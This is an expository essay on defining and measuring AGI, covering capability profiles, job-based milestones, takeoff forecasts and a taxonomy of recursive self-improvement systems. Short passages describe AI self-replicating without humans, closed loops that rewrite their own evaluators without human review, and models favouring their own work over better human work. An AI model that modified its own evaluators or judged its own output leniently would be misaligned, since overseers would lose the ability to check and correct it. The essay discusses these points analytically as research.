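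Fourati also imagines a GPT-6 that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30 percent on long-term memory storage. That change would raise the arithmetic mean by 3 points and the geometric mean from 16 to 55. So for a profile like GPT-5's, the geometric mean mostly measures one ability.

As outside support, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24 percent is close to its scores of 10 to 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of the puzzles, and that GPT-4's 7 percent is close to its 6 percent on a different benchmark, BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved can't be directly compared with a percentage of human ability, and Fourati uses a different benchmark for each model.

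Fourati is more convincing in pointing out that the same problem recurs within each ability. GPT-5's score of 70 percent for on-the-spot reasoning is itself an average, and a weighted geometric mean would reduce it to 19 percent because GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They describe a system that scores 90 percent overall but zero on memory storage, and say its amnesia would severely limit it. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

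### Uneven profiles

GPT-5's scores range from 0 to 100 percent across abilities, a pattern researchers call "jagged". Morris and colleagues describe the same pattern in frontier models generally, which can perform like experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. They argue that measuring this unevenness matters for safety and governance as well as for users.

Raw benchmark scores are poor evidence of unevenness, though. In figures collected by AGI Society, Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Astra may be much better at mathematics than at automation, or AutomationBench may just be harder. To find out, researchers need a common unit, so Morris and colleagues convert scores into distances from the human average. ARC-AGI-3 also allows a direct comparison with people. Astra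 took fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the benchmark's levels.

Performance can also be uneven within a single ability. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of competence next to "holes" where errors are common, so a small change in a question's wording or format can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake. It cites a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made them worse at others that looked similar. Even a profile with many more than ten parts might not reveal these holes, because two versions of a question can fall under the same heading.

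It is unclear how long the unevenness will last. According to *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026), systematic study of it is at an early stage, and combining models with different strengths might smooth it out. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, as today's models are. If so, no AI will ever be at a human level in every ability, because by the time its weakest abilities reach that level, the others will be far above it.

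### The strange-intelligence objection

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) concludes that researchers should stop describing AI progress as a ladder from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence. It starts from Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which far exceed people in some areas and fall far below them in others. Such systems could keep gaining ability without ever going through a humanlike stage.

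An uneven profile doesn't by itself rule out a single scale. Every climber who reaches a summit has passed the three-quarter mark, whichever path they took, and a system could likewise reach an overall human level with a mix of strengths very unlike a human's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this but argue that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. There are enormously many of both, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no non-arbitrary way to sort them into types and weight the types. A formula can always give a precise score, but another formula, about as plausible, will give a very different one. They think formulas that penalize severe weaknesses, such as the geometric mean,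 are just as arbitrary. In their view, using only tasks that people care about doesn't help either, because it favours the particular things humans happen to be good at.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose calling minds "familiar" or "strange" instead of higher or lower. A mind is familiar to the extent that it resembles ours, so a dog's is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI is the strangest yet. They expect strange minds to make mistakes that look absurd to us. An image classifier, for example, can mislabel a picture after changes that no person would notice. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as proof that humans lack general intelligence. They conclude that neither a bizarre failure on one task nor a high score on an IQ test is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

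They also predict that as long as AI has a different architecture from ours, people will probably continue to outperform it at some things, so savant-like systems are much more likely than a superintelligence that beats us at virtually everything. This is weaker than their argument about weights. Different architectures are a good reason to expect AI and humans to have different weak points, but not to expect AI's weak points to stay below the human level.

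### The case for keeping one number

Some comparisons don't depend on how the abilities are weighted. If one system scores at least as high as another on every ability and higher on some, it has the higher average under any positive weights. GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities and the same on the other three, so it did better on these tests no matter how much mathematics counts relative to hearing.

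Abilities also tend to improve together. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many capabilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computing used to pretrain them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that correlations between abilities are weak, so one number can predict a lot when those correlations are strong.

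The research group Epoch AI publishes such a number. It scores GPT-4 (March 2023) at 126, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) at 153 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) at 162. Arbitrary weights do little harm when the number is used to follow a trend like this, as long as they stay the same. Similarly, a consumer price index shows inflation even though its basket of goods matches no actual household. The number is less useful for choosing between close rivals. GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 are less than a point apart, well within the uncertainty, but could still have quite different strengths.

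A system can have a single summary score and still have an uneven profile of abilities. Genewein and colleagues hold that a universal measure of intelligence could rise smoothly with computing power even though any actual system's profile stays uneven relative to people.

But correlations across models provide no information about an ability that all the models lack. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero for memory storage, so it doesn't vary between them, and correlations would give no basis for including it in a scale.

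The comparison between AI and people is harder to defend. Without the cap, GPT-5 would score above most adults in mathematics and below almost all of them in remembering the previous day, so their overall ranking depends on the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about this case, and the term "human-level" relies on this comparison. Their objection is weaker against superintelligence, because a system that outperformed people in every domain would score higher under any weights. But Bostrom's definition requires only "virtually all" domains, so someone still has to decide how much the exceptions count.

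## Grading by the work an AI can take over

Some scales rank AI systems by the work they could take over from people, because a job requires many abilities and a system that lacks one of them will usually do the job badly. The job also determines how much each ability matters, so nobody has to choose how to weight them.

### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its employees a scale with five stages:

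1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems about as well as a highly educated person.
3. Agents, which can take actions on a user's behalf.
4. Innovators, which can help to invent things.
5. Organisations, which can do the work of a whole organisation.

OpenAI placed itself at the first stage, close to the second. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that o1 had reached the second.

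The stages are defined by kinds of work and have no minimum scores, so it is hard to say when a system has reached one. Astra can operate a computer, but it scores 72.6 percent on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, according to figures collected by AGI Society. Whether that makes it an agent depends on how reliable an agent has to be. Astra also helped verify the Navier–Stokes proof, which seems like the work of an innovator.

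### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Ajeya Cotra, editor of the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed a more exact scale in April 2026. It ranks the machines in an economic sector by what would happen if all the people stopped working. Y is the sector's present output, A is its output if the people stopped working, and H is its output if the people kept working and the machines disappeared.

| Milestone | Condition | Meaning |
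|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | A > 0 | Machines can make some progress alone |
| Parity | A > H | Losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | A > Y | Output would rise if the people left |

Farming hasn't reached adequacy, because tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle without farmers. Chess is past supremacy, because a human partner can at best approve the computer's moves. Anyone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would therefore leave humans out.

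People and machines depend on each other, so A and H need not add up to Y, and parity is a weaker condition than it sounds. Cotra guesses that farm yields would fall by well over 90 percent without modern machinery. If they fell by 92 percent, people without the machinery would produce 8 percent of today's output. Machines that could produce 10 percent without people would then be past parity, although losing the farmers would still cause a famine.

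Cotra earlier defined full automation of AI research as the point at which firing a company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25 percent. She now describes that point as somewhat beyond parity. This is probably right in practice, but it doesn't follow from the definitions. If firing the staff slowed progress by 20 percent and removing the AI slowed it by only 10 percent, the company would meet the earlier definition without reaching parity.

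She applies the milestones to two sectors, AI research and AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants. In April she thought AI had probably not reached adequacy even in research, though she wouldn't have been shocked to learn that it had. She expected that huge teams of agents left alone would get stuck and progress would halt within weeks. She guessed that research parity might come a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year.

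Nobody is likely to run the experiment, because a company has no reason to hand its research to agents that can barely do it. Agents could therefore reach adequacy without anyone noticing.

The production milestones also depend on how widely people have deployed AI. In January 2026, Cotra proposed a related milestone in Planned Obsolescence, a population of AI systems that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. She thought such a population more likely than not within ten years. An AI clever enough to run a power grid would fail the test if nobody had built the robots it needed. The Levels of AGI exclude deployment on principle, but Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage, because she expects companies to automate their supply chains as soon as AI can do the work. Anyone who doubts that they will has a substantive disagreement with her about the future.

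### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, focuses on one employer, the leading AI company. In its scenario *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) defined four levels in *Takeoff Forecast*, the forecast behind that scenario.

| Level | Work | Required quality | Estimated speed-up of AI progress |
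|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Coding for AI research | The company's best coder | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All AI research | The best human researcher | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | All AI research | Far beyond the best researcher | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task | Far beyond the best professional | 2,000 times |

The first three levels also have conditions on speed and numbers. With 5 percent of its computing budget, the company must be able to run 30 agents for each of its human researchers, and each agent must finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best person. A company with 200 researchers would have 6,000 agents doing the work of 180,000 copies of its best coder, or 900 copies for each researcher.

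The speed condition applies to finished tasks, so an agent that writes quickly but makes many false starts might fail it. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes a similar definition by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, which also has 30 AI systems per researcher but has each of them *thinking* at 30 times human speed.

The superhuman coder's estimated speed-up is 5, far below 900, because coding is only part of research. Experiments take time to run, and people have to interpret them and decide what to try next. If coding took half the time in a research cycle and became 100 times faster, the whole cycle would take 50.5% as long, a speed-up of just under 2. Kokotajlo and Lifland reach 5 partly by assuming that a company with abundant coders could be more flexible about which projects it runs. They call the breakdown a best guess, and later added a warning that the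 whole forecast relies heavily on intuition.

### The gap rule in numbers

The two highest levels require a margin over the best human, and the rule for setting it is the most original part of the series. A superintelligent AI researcher must exceed the company's best researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure both gaps on a logarithmic scale, by counting doublings in the value of a researcher's work. If M is the median researcher's value, T the best researcher's and S the threshold, then

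log S − log T = 2 × (log T − log M), so S = T³ / M².

If the best researcher is worth 4 median ones, the gap between them is two doublings. The AI has to be four doublings above the best researcher, which makes it worth 64 median researchers.

| Best researcher, in median researchers | Threshold, in median researchers | Threshold, in best researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 64 | 16 |
| 8 | 512 | 64 |
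| 10 | 1,000 | 100 |

This criterion puts a number on the margin that Good and Bostrom left vague, and unlike a percentile it has no ceiling. But the threshold is very sensitive to how much better the best researcher is than the median one, which nobody has measured well. If one forecaster thinks the best researcher is as productive as 4 median ones and another thinks 8, their thresholds differ by a factor of eight. The threshold also depends on staffing. If the company hired many beginners and its median researcher became half as good, the threshold would rise fourfold in absolute terms.

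The definition is also worded inconsistently. It describes the AI's lead as twice the human gap in log space, but also as "2 doublings more" than the human gap. The two descriptions agree only when the best researcher is worth exactly 4 median ones. If the best researcher is worth 8, the first description gives a threshold of 512 median researchers and the second gives 256.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced doublings with standard deviations. It ranks the AI within a hypothetical, unlimited pool of researchers drawn from the process that produced the company's staff, then converts the AI's percentile into standard deviations above the median. Since the median is at zero, the threshold is three times the best researcher's score.

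In a company of 1,000 researchers, the best researcher is at roughly the 99.9th percentile, or 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. The threshold is then 9.27, which about one in 10²⁰ of the imaginary researchers would reach. For a company of 100, the threshold is 6.98, which about one in 670 billion would reach. So a larger company has a higher threshold, even if its researchers are no better on average.

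The value of such an AI depends on how value rises with each standard deviation. Suppose again that the best researcher is worth 4 median ones. The threshold is 64 median researchers, as before, if each standard deviation multiplies value by the same factor, but only 10 if each adds the same amount. We can't tell from data on human researchers which is right at 9 standard deviations, because nobody has been that far from the median.

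### Changing definitions

Besides changing the gap rule, the December 2025 revision made the "Automated Coder" the main coding milestone. This is a system that, working alone on 5 percent of the company's computing power, does as much coding as the human coders would without AI. The superhuman AI researcher must now match a staff in which every researcher is as good as the company's best, instead of being 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous.

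AI Futures Project also added Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, a level between the superintelligent researcher and full superintelligence. TED-AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its working definition is that, with three months' preparation and a large technology company's resources, it could fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States. Superintelligence must do those jobs with the margin the gap rule requires. The median professional in that rule is now a hypothetical person of median ability among everyone who took the SATs, trained for the job, so the threshold doesn't depend on who happens to enter a profession.

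In 2026 the group began to describe the two lower milestones by whether a company would rather give up human workers or AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) places the Automated Coder at the point where a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. This applies Cotra's parity to coding. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) described the superhuman AI researcher in roughly the same way, as the point where the company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best researchers without AI.

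A criterion based on a firing preference is easier to picture than one based on 6,000 agents working at 30 times human speed, and it accounts for every bottleneck in the work. But "superhuman AI researcher in 2027" now describes a much weaker system than it did in April 2025. Even specialists can miss the change. Cunningham, for example, lists the old condition of 30 times the speed and 30 times the copies under the December 2025 update, which had dropped it.

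### The November 2026 forecast

*AI 2027* had a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. With median parameters, the same group's December 2025 model gave a date of December 2031. The date moved mostly because the group changed its modelling, rather than because of new evidence about AI.

That model relied on METR's time horizons, which measure an AI by how long people take to do the coding tasks it can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They came to prefer extrapolating how much AI speeds up software engineers. They track the speed-up minus one, so a rise from 1.25 to 1.5 times counts as a doubling.

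In November 2026, all the forecasters in Lifland and colleagues' update expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down by a substantial amount. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of TED-AI before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

The main reason was a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is consistent with taking four fifths of a doubling (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

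| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate self-reported gains in productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate the speed-up per point on Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 (median) |

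The dates agree fairly well, but this is less reassuring than it looks because the methods share evidence. They draw on METR's estimate, on self-reports or on Anthropic's own figures, and METR's estimate is also about Anthropic. That estimate is wide, too, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Four fifths of that acceleration, calculated in the same way, is 1.2 to 2.4 times.

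The February date deserves the least weight. Even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026. Keeping only the runs that match that speed-up means relying on a small share of the runs from a model that was just badly wrong, for reasons the forecasters have not worked out. Still, extending recent progress in a straight line, with no further acceleration, also gives 2027.

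### Grading models on real work

Benchmarks built from job tasks can make AI look closer to replacing workers than it is. For GDPval, OpenAI had hundreds of experts create realistic tasks from many occupations. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on the benchmark soon after its release, but AI's effects on the economy remained muted.

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried a more direct test in February 2026 by giving AI his own work. The AI failed every task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) expanded his attempt into a collection of tasks the organisation does regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. A model has to gather context and use tools, and staff grade the result against a rubric based on what they expect from a human colleague. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6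 Astra led with an average score of 65 percent.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November on six models, including the successors of those two. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65. None of the six met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem when a system has to check its own work.

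A model can average 82 percent without a single pass because the rubric gives partial credit. That saves a lot of work for a manager who can finish the remaining fifth, but the manager still can't give the whole job to the model. An Automated Coder or a superhuman AI researcher would have to be able to take over the whole job in its own field.

The scores also distinguish models that perform similarly on benchmarks. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch AI's capability index, but their scores on Epoch AI's own work are 17 points apart. Their predecessors were close on both measures. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1.

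But Epoch AI is one small research organisation, and its work is not typical of the economy. A different selection of jobs can reverse the ranking. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, although they find it bad at software engineering. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in eleven fields, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. They chose fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate.

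### Why verdicts on AGI differ

In 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When commentators argued in January 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 met this definition, Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence, pointing out, for example, that it could not run a profitable vending machine. She attributed such failures to deeper weaknesses in learning on the job and long-term memory rather than to a missing prompt or workflow.

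The same argument returned in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Huang said that AGI had arrived. Because neither explained what he meant by AGI, AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. The results are mixed:

- For Turing's imitation game, which tests humanlike conversation, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.
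- Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, but the benchmark's makers warn that mastering it would not prove AGI.
- It scored 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam and 57.2 percent, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam.
- Several other proposed abilities remain untested in Astra.

The critic Gary Marcus answered Huang with another test, a list of ten very different tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage. They would treat success on eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality.

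AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. A stronger internal model at OpenAI produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. Both models' work may count when judging what AI can do, but only Astra's should count when judging whether Astra is an AGI.

Researchers who broadly agree about what current models do still disagree about whether those models count as AGI. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because mastering language opens up an unlimited range of tasks. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told him that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than a person reads, let alone the whole internet. A model that could do every job might still fail to meet that standard.

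Legg's threshold, which he calls "Minimal AGI", lies between these, at level 2 of the Levels of AGI. He thinks it is too early to say that AI has reached it, but AI Futures Project notes that since 2001 he has consistently given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tests how much depends on the definition. It groups definitions into five families by what they count as an achievement, and adds a sixth position that rejects any single threshold. Its author, J. E. Aguilera Briones, rated an example of each family as high, partial or low on five criteria. He then applied them all to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

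| What the definition counts | Clear test | Breadth | Says whether autonomy matters | Clear comparison group | Stable over time | Is the claim right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Economic substitution | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided |
| Levels of capability | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
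| Profile of mental abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Efficiency of learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Rejects a single threshold | Low | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Declines to answer |

Only the first family, which has the weakest ratings, can certify the claim. Whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks, even after seeing what the system does well. The mention of a well-educated adult makes the claim sound stronger than it is. *A Definition of AGI* also compares systems with a well-educated adult, but it requires a system to match that adult across the whole profile, including memory.

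Aguilera Briones did all the rating himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 systems, so the last column does not assess Astra. The "no" for efficiency of learning is now the most doubtful rating. It rests on a 2025 competition in which the best entry solved 24 percent of a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and newer models do far better on puzzles of this kind. For economic substitution, Epoch AI's results count against the claim, but only for the kinds of work that Epoch AI does.

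A defender of the claim could reply that the stricter families of definitions require too much. If a system does most of what an educated adult gets paid for, it may hardly matter that its memory works differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* accepts this argument as legitimate, but treats it as a case for choosing one definition over another, and holds that people with a stake in the answer should make that case openly. The ratings are also based on the assumption that definitions are meant to settle public disputes, such as whether a contract or regulation now applies. A regulator who wants early warning might reasonably choose a looser definition and tolerate some false alarms.

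According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the writer Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". That description fits Epoch AI's results better than a plain yes or no, though it would be no use in a contract that takes effect when AGI arrives.

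## Optimising a fixed target and revising oneself in general

The scales described so far don't measure whether a system can change itself. The term "self-improving AI" doesn't clarify much, because people use it both for a chatbot that corrects its own draft and for a hypothetical machine that rewrites its own goals. Such systems differ in what they may change, what stays fixed, and who or what judges the result.

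Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, provide a notation for this. S_t is the system after t rounds of improvement, an updater U_t generates candidate changes to it, and an evaluator J_t guides the choice between them. In simplified form,

S_{t+1} = the candidate from U_t(S_t) that J_t rates best.

In the simplest kind of fixed-target optimisation, U and J never change, and only S gets better. Some systems revise part of U but still have to satisfy the same J. In general self-revision, a system can change S, U and J in many domains.

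### Yampolskiy's three levels

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorts programs by what their changes to themselves achieve:

1. Self-modification changes a program's code without making it better at anything. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves so that detection software won't recognise them.
2. Self-improvement, the weak form, tunes a program against a well-understood measure of success. A genetic algorithm, for instance, varies a population of candidate solutions and keeps those that score highest.
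3. Recursive self-improvement, the strong form, makes a program better at getting better. Such a program could replace its original algorithm with a completely different one, and do so several times.

Yampolskiy knew of no working example of the strong form. Eleven years later, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, conclude that no deployed system has convincingly achieved it. Adding hardware doesn't count as the strong form. A program that buys more memory may run faster, but it would have to engineer a better kind of memory to qualify.

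It is also not enough for a program to work on itself. Yampolskiy's example is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. It might gain 20 percent in speed the first time it optimises its own source code, 3 percent the second time and soon nothing. If later gains kept shrinking in that proportion, the total would never exceed about 24 percent. The compiler gets faster but acquires no new ways to optimise code, so it soon has no improvements left to make to itself.

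Yampolskiy adds that, in theory, the strong form escapes diminishing returns. This claim combines a fact about a program's design with a prediction about its results. A program could find better and better methods of improvement and still slow down because the remaining problems are harder. Conversely, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a system can keep producing better agents with an update strategy that never changes, so rising scores don't show that it has become better at improving. The system's level therefore depends on how its updater changes, which has to be measured separately.

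### What improves, and who checks it

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and classifies them along two axes, one of which is what the system improves.

| What improves | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in deployment | An agent revises its answers or saves a new skill for later | 393 |
| The model, through training | A model learns from solutions that it generated itself | 340 |
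| The evaluator | A model learns to grade work more accurately | 318 |
| The research process | Agents run experiments and discover algorithms | 139 |

The other 60 papers are about theory, limits and safety.

The second axis is loop closure. At the open end, a person reviews each change. In the middle, an automatic signal such as a test suite selects the changes, and people audit the outcome. At the closed end, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review.

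The survey's central distinction is between "bounded self-refinement" and "open-ended" recursive self-improvement. Bounded self-refinement is fixed-target optimisation, in which the system improves against an external evaluator that stays the same. An open-ended system also changes the criteria for improvement or the mechanism by which it improves, and no fixed external standard constrains it.

Whether a system runs in a closed loop doesn't determine whether it optimises a fixed target or revises itself in general. An agent can run unattended for weeks against a test it can't edit, and engineers who check every change by hand can still rewrite the test each morning. Chen and colleagues therefore reserve the open-ended category for closed loops that also modify their own evaluators.

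They find that nearly all of the 1,250 papers study bounded self-improvement, mostly with people auditing the results. Their sample favours recent papers in busy areas, and one person classified the papers, but neither problem seems large enough to overturn the result. A more serious problem is that companies don't publish all their work, and the most advanced self-improvement may well be happening inside them.

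### Four systems

The three questions have quite different answers for four well-known designs.

| System | What it may change | What it can never change | What judges a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural architecture search | The design of another network | The search algorithm, the available building blocks, the accuracy test | Accuracy on held-out examples |
| AlphaEvolve | Code that the user has marked; optionally, some of its own prompts | The user's scoring function, the rest of the user's code, the weights of its language models | The scoring function |
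| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own tools and workflow | Its language model, the rules for keeping and choosing agents, the benchmark | A coding benchmark |
| Gödel machine | All its software, including its utility function | A few variables reserved for the hardware, and anything it cannot prove worth changing | A proof, based on its current utility function |

**Neural architecture search** automates the design of neural networks. A search program proposes a design, trains a network with it, measures the network's accuracy on examples held back from training, and uses the result to choose the next design. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang give it as an example of weak self-improvement, although the search program is improving a different program. If a design has ten layers and each layer can be one of five types, there are about 9.8 million possible designs. The search might find the best of them, but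 it can't add a sixth type of layer.

**AlphaEvolve**, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has far more room because it edits computer code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, summarise the division of labour as a human defining "What?" and the system working out "How?". The user supplies a first program, which can be crude, marks the parts that the system may edit, and writes a function that scores any version. AlphaEvolve then repeats a short cycle:

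1. It picks an earlier program from its database.
2. It gives Gemini language models that program, its scores and some other successful attempts, and asks for an edit.
3. It runs the edited program through the scoring function.
4. It stores the program and its score in the database.

With this method, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, from an algorithm that Volker Strassen published 56 years earlier. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent.

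AlphaEvolve has also sped up the training of the models it runs on. According to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, AlphaEvolve made one operation in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent. These figures imply that the operation took up only about 5 percent of training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved only that much. AlphaEvolve benefits from faster training only if people train a new Gemini and connect it to the system.

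The scoring function is harder to write than this division of labour suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. So it is people who change the evaluator over the life of a project.

The **Darwin Gödel Machine** (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a system in which coding agents modify their own code. It began with a simple agent that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system selected an agent from its archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. The agent examined logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The system then tested the resulting agent on the benchmark and added it to the archive if it could still edit code. The underlying language model stayed frozen.

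The best score on SWE-bench, which consists of problems in existing software projects, rose from 20 to 50 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the best score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents also acquired more precise editing tools and began making several attempts at a problem and having a model choose the best.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested whether better agents also became better at improving agents by comparing the full system with a version in which the original agent made every modification. That version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off and it finished behind the full system. This is fairly good evidence that the self-modification helped, at least over 80 rounds.

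The improvements also carried over to another model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19 percent on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5 percent. Transfer between benchmarks was less consistent. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, close to the score of the agent that evolved on Polyglot, but the latter scored only 24.5 percent on SWE-bench.

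The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that writes better code will also be better at modifying itself. This is reasonable when the part it modifies is code, but the assumption wouldn't hold for most other skills. An agent that got better at diagnosing diseases, for example, would have no particular advantage in rewriting itself. The system is therefore far from self-revision across domains.

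**The Gödel machine**, the older theoretical design behind the name, has neither a frozen model nor a benchmark. In the version that Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed, the initial software has one part that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. Axioms describe the hardware, the software itself, what is known about the environment, and a utility function u that measures expected future success. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

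u(make this rewrite now) > u(keep searching).

When the proof searcher finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any of its software, including the searcher itself. The right-hand side already accounts for every other rewrite the searcher might find later. The proof therefore shows that making this change now is better than waiting for another, which is a much stronger result than showing that the change is an improvement.

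The machine can replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. Schmidhuber mentions an uninteresting environment in which the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible. There the machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, because the extra computation slows it down.

A Gödel machine's main limitation is that it must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time and memory will also miss many proofs that do exist. Engineers constantly adopt changes that they have tested but could never prove beneficial, so Schmidhuber's reply that humans can't do much with unprovable improvements either is unconvincing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues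 dropped the proof requirement for the same reason and used a benchmark instead. Their system works, but a higher benchmark score, unlike a proof, doesn't guarantee that the agent has got better in general.

### Why gains against a fixed target shrink

One reason is simply that scores have a maximum, but gains usually shrink well before a system reaches it. Suppose each candidate is an independent draw from a source that never improves. The nth candidate then has a 1 in n chance of being the best so far, so the expected number of records in n tries is

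1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

Among independent random tries, about 5 of the first 80 would set a new record, and about 7 of the first 800, so ten times the work adds only about two records. Real systems do better because they build on their best candidates, and the Darwin Gödel Machine also improves the process that generates them, but the easiest improvements still tend to come first.

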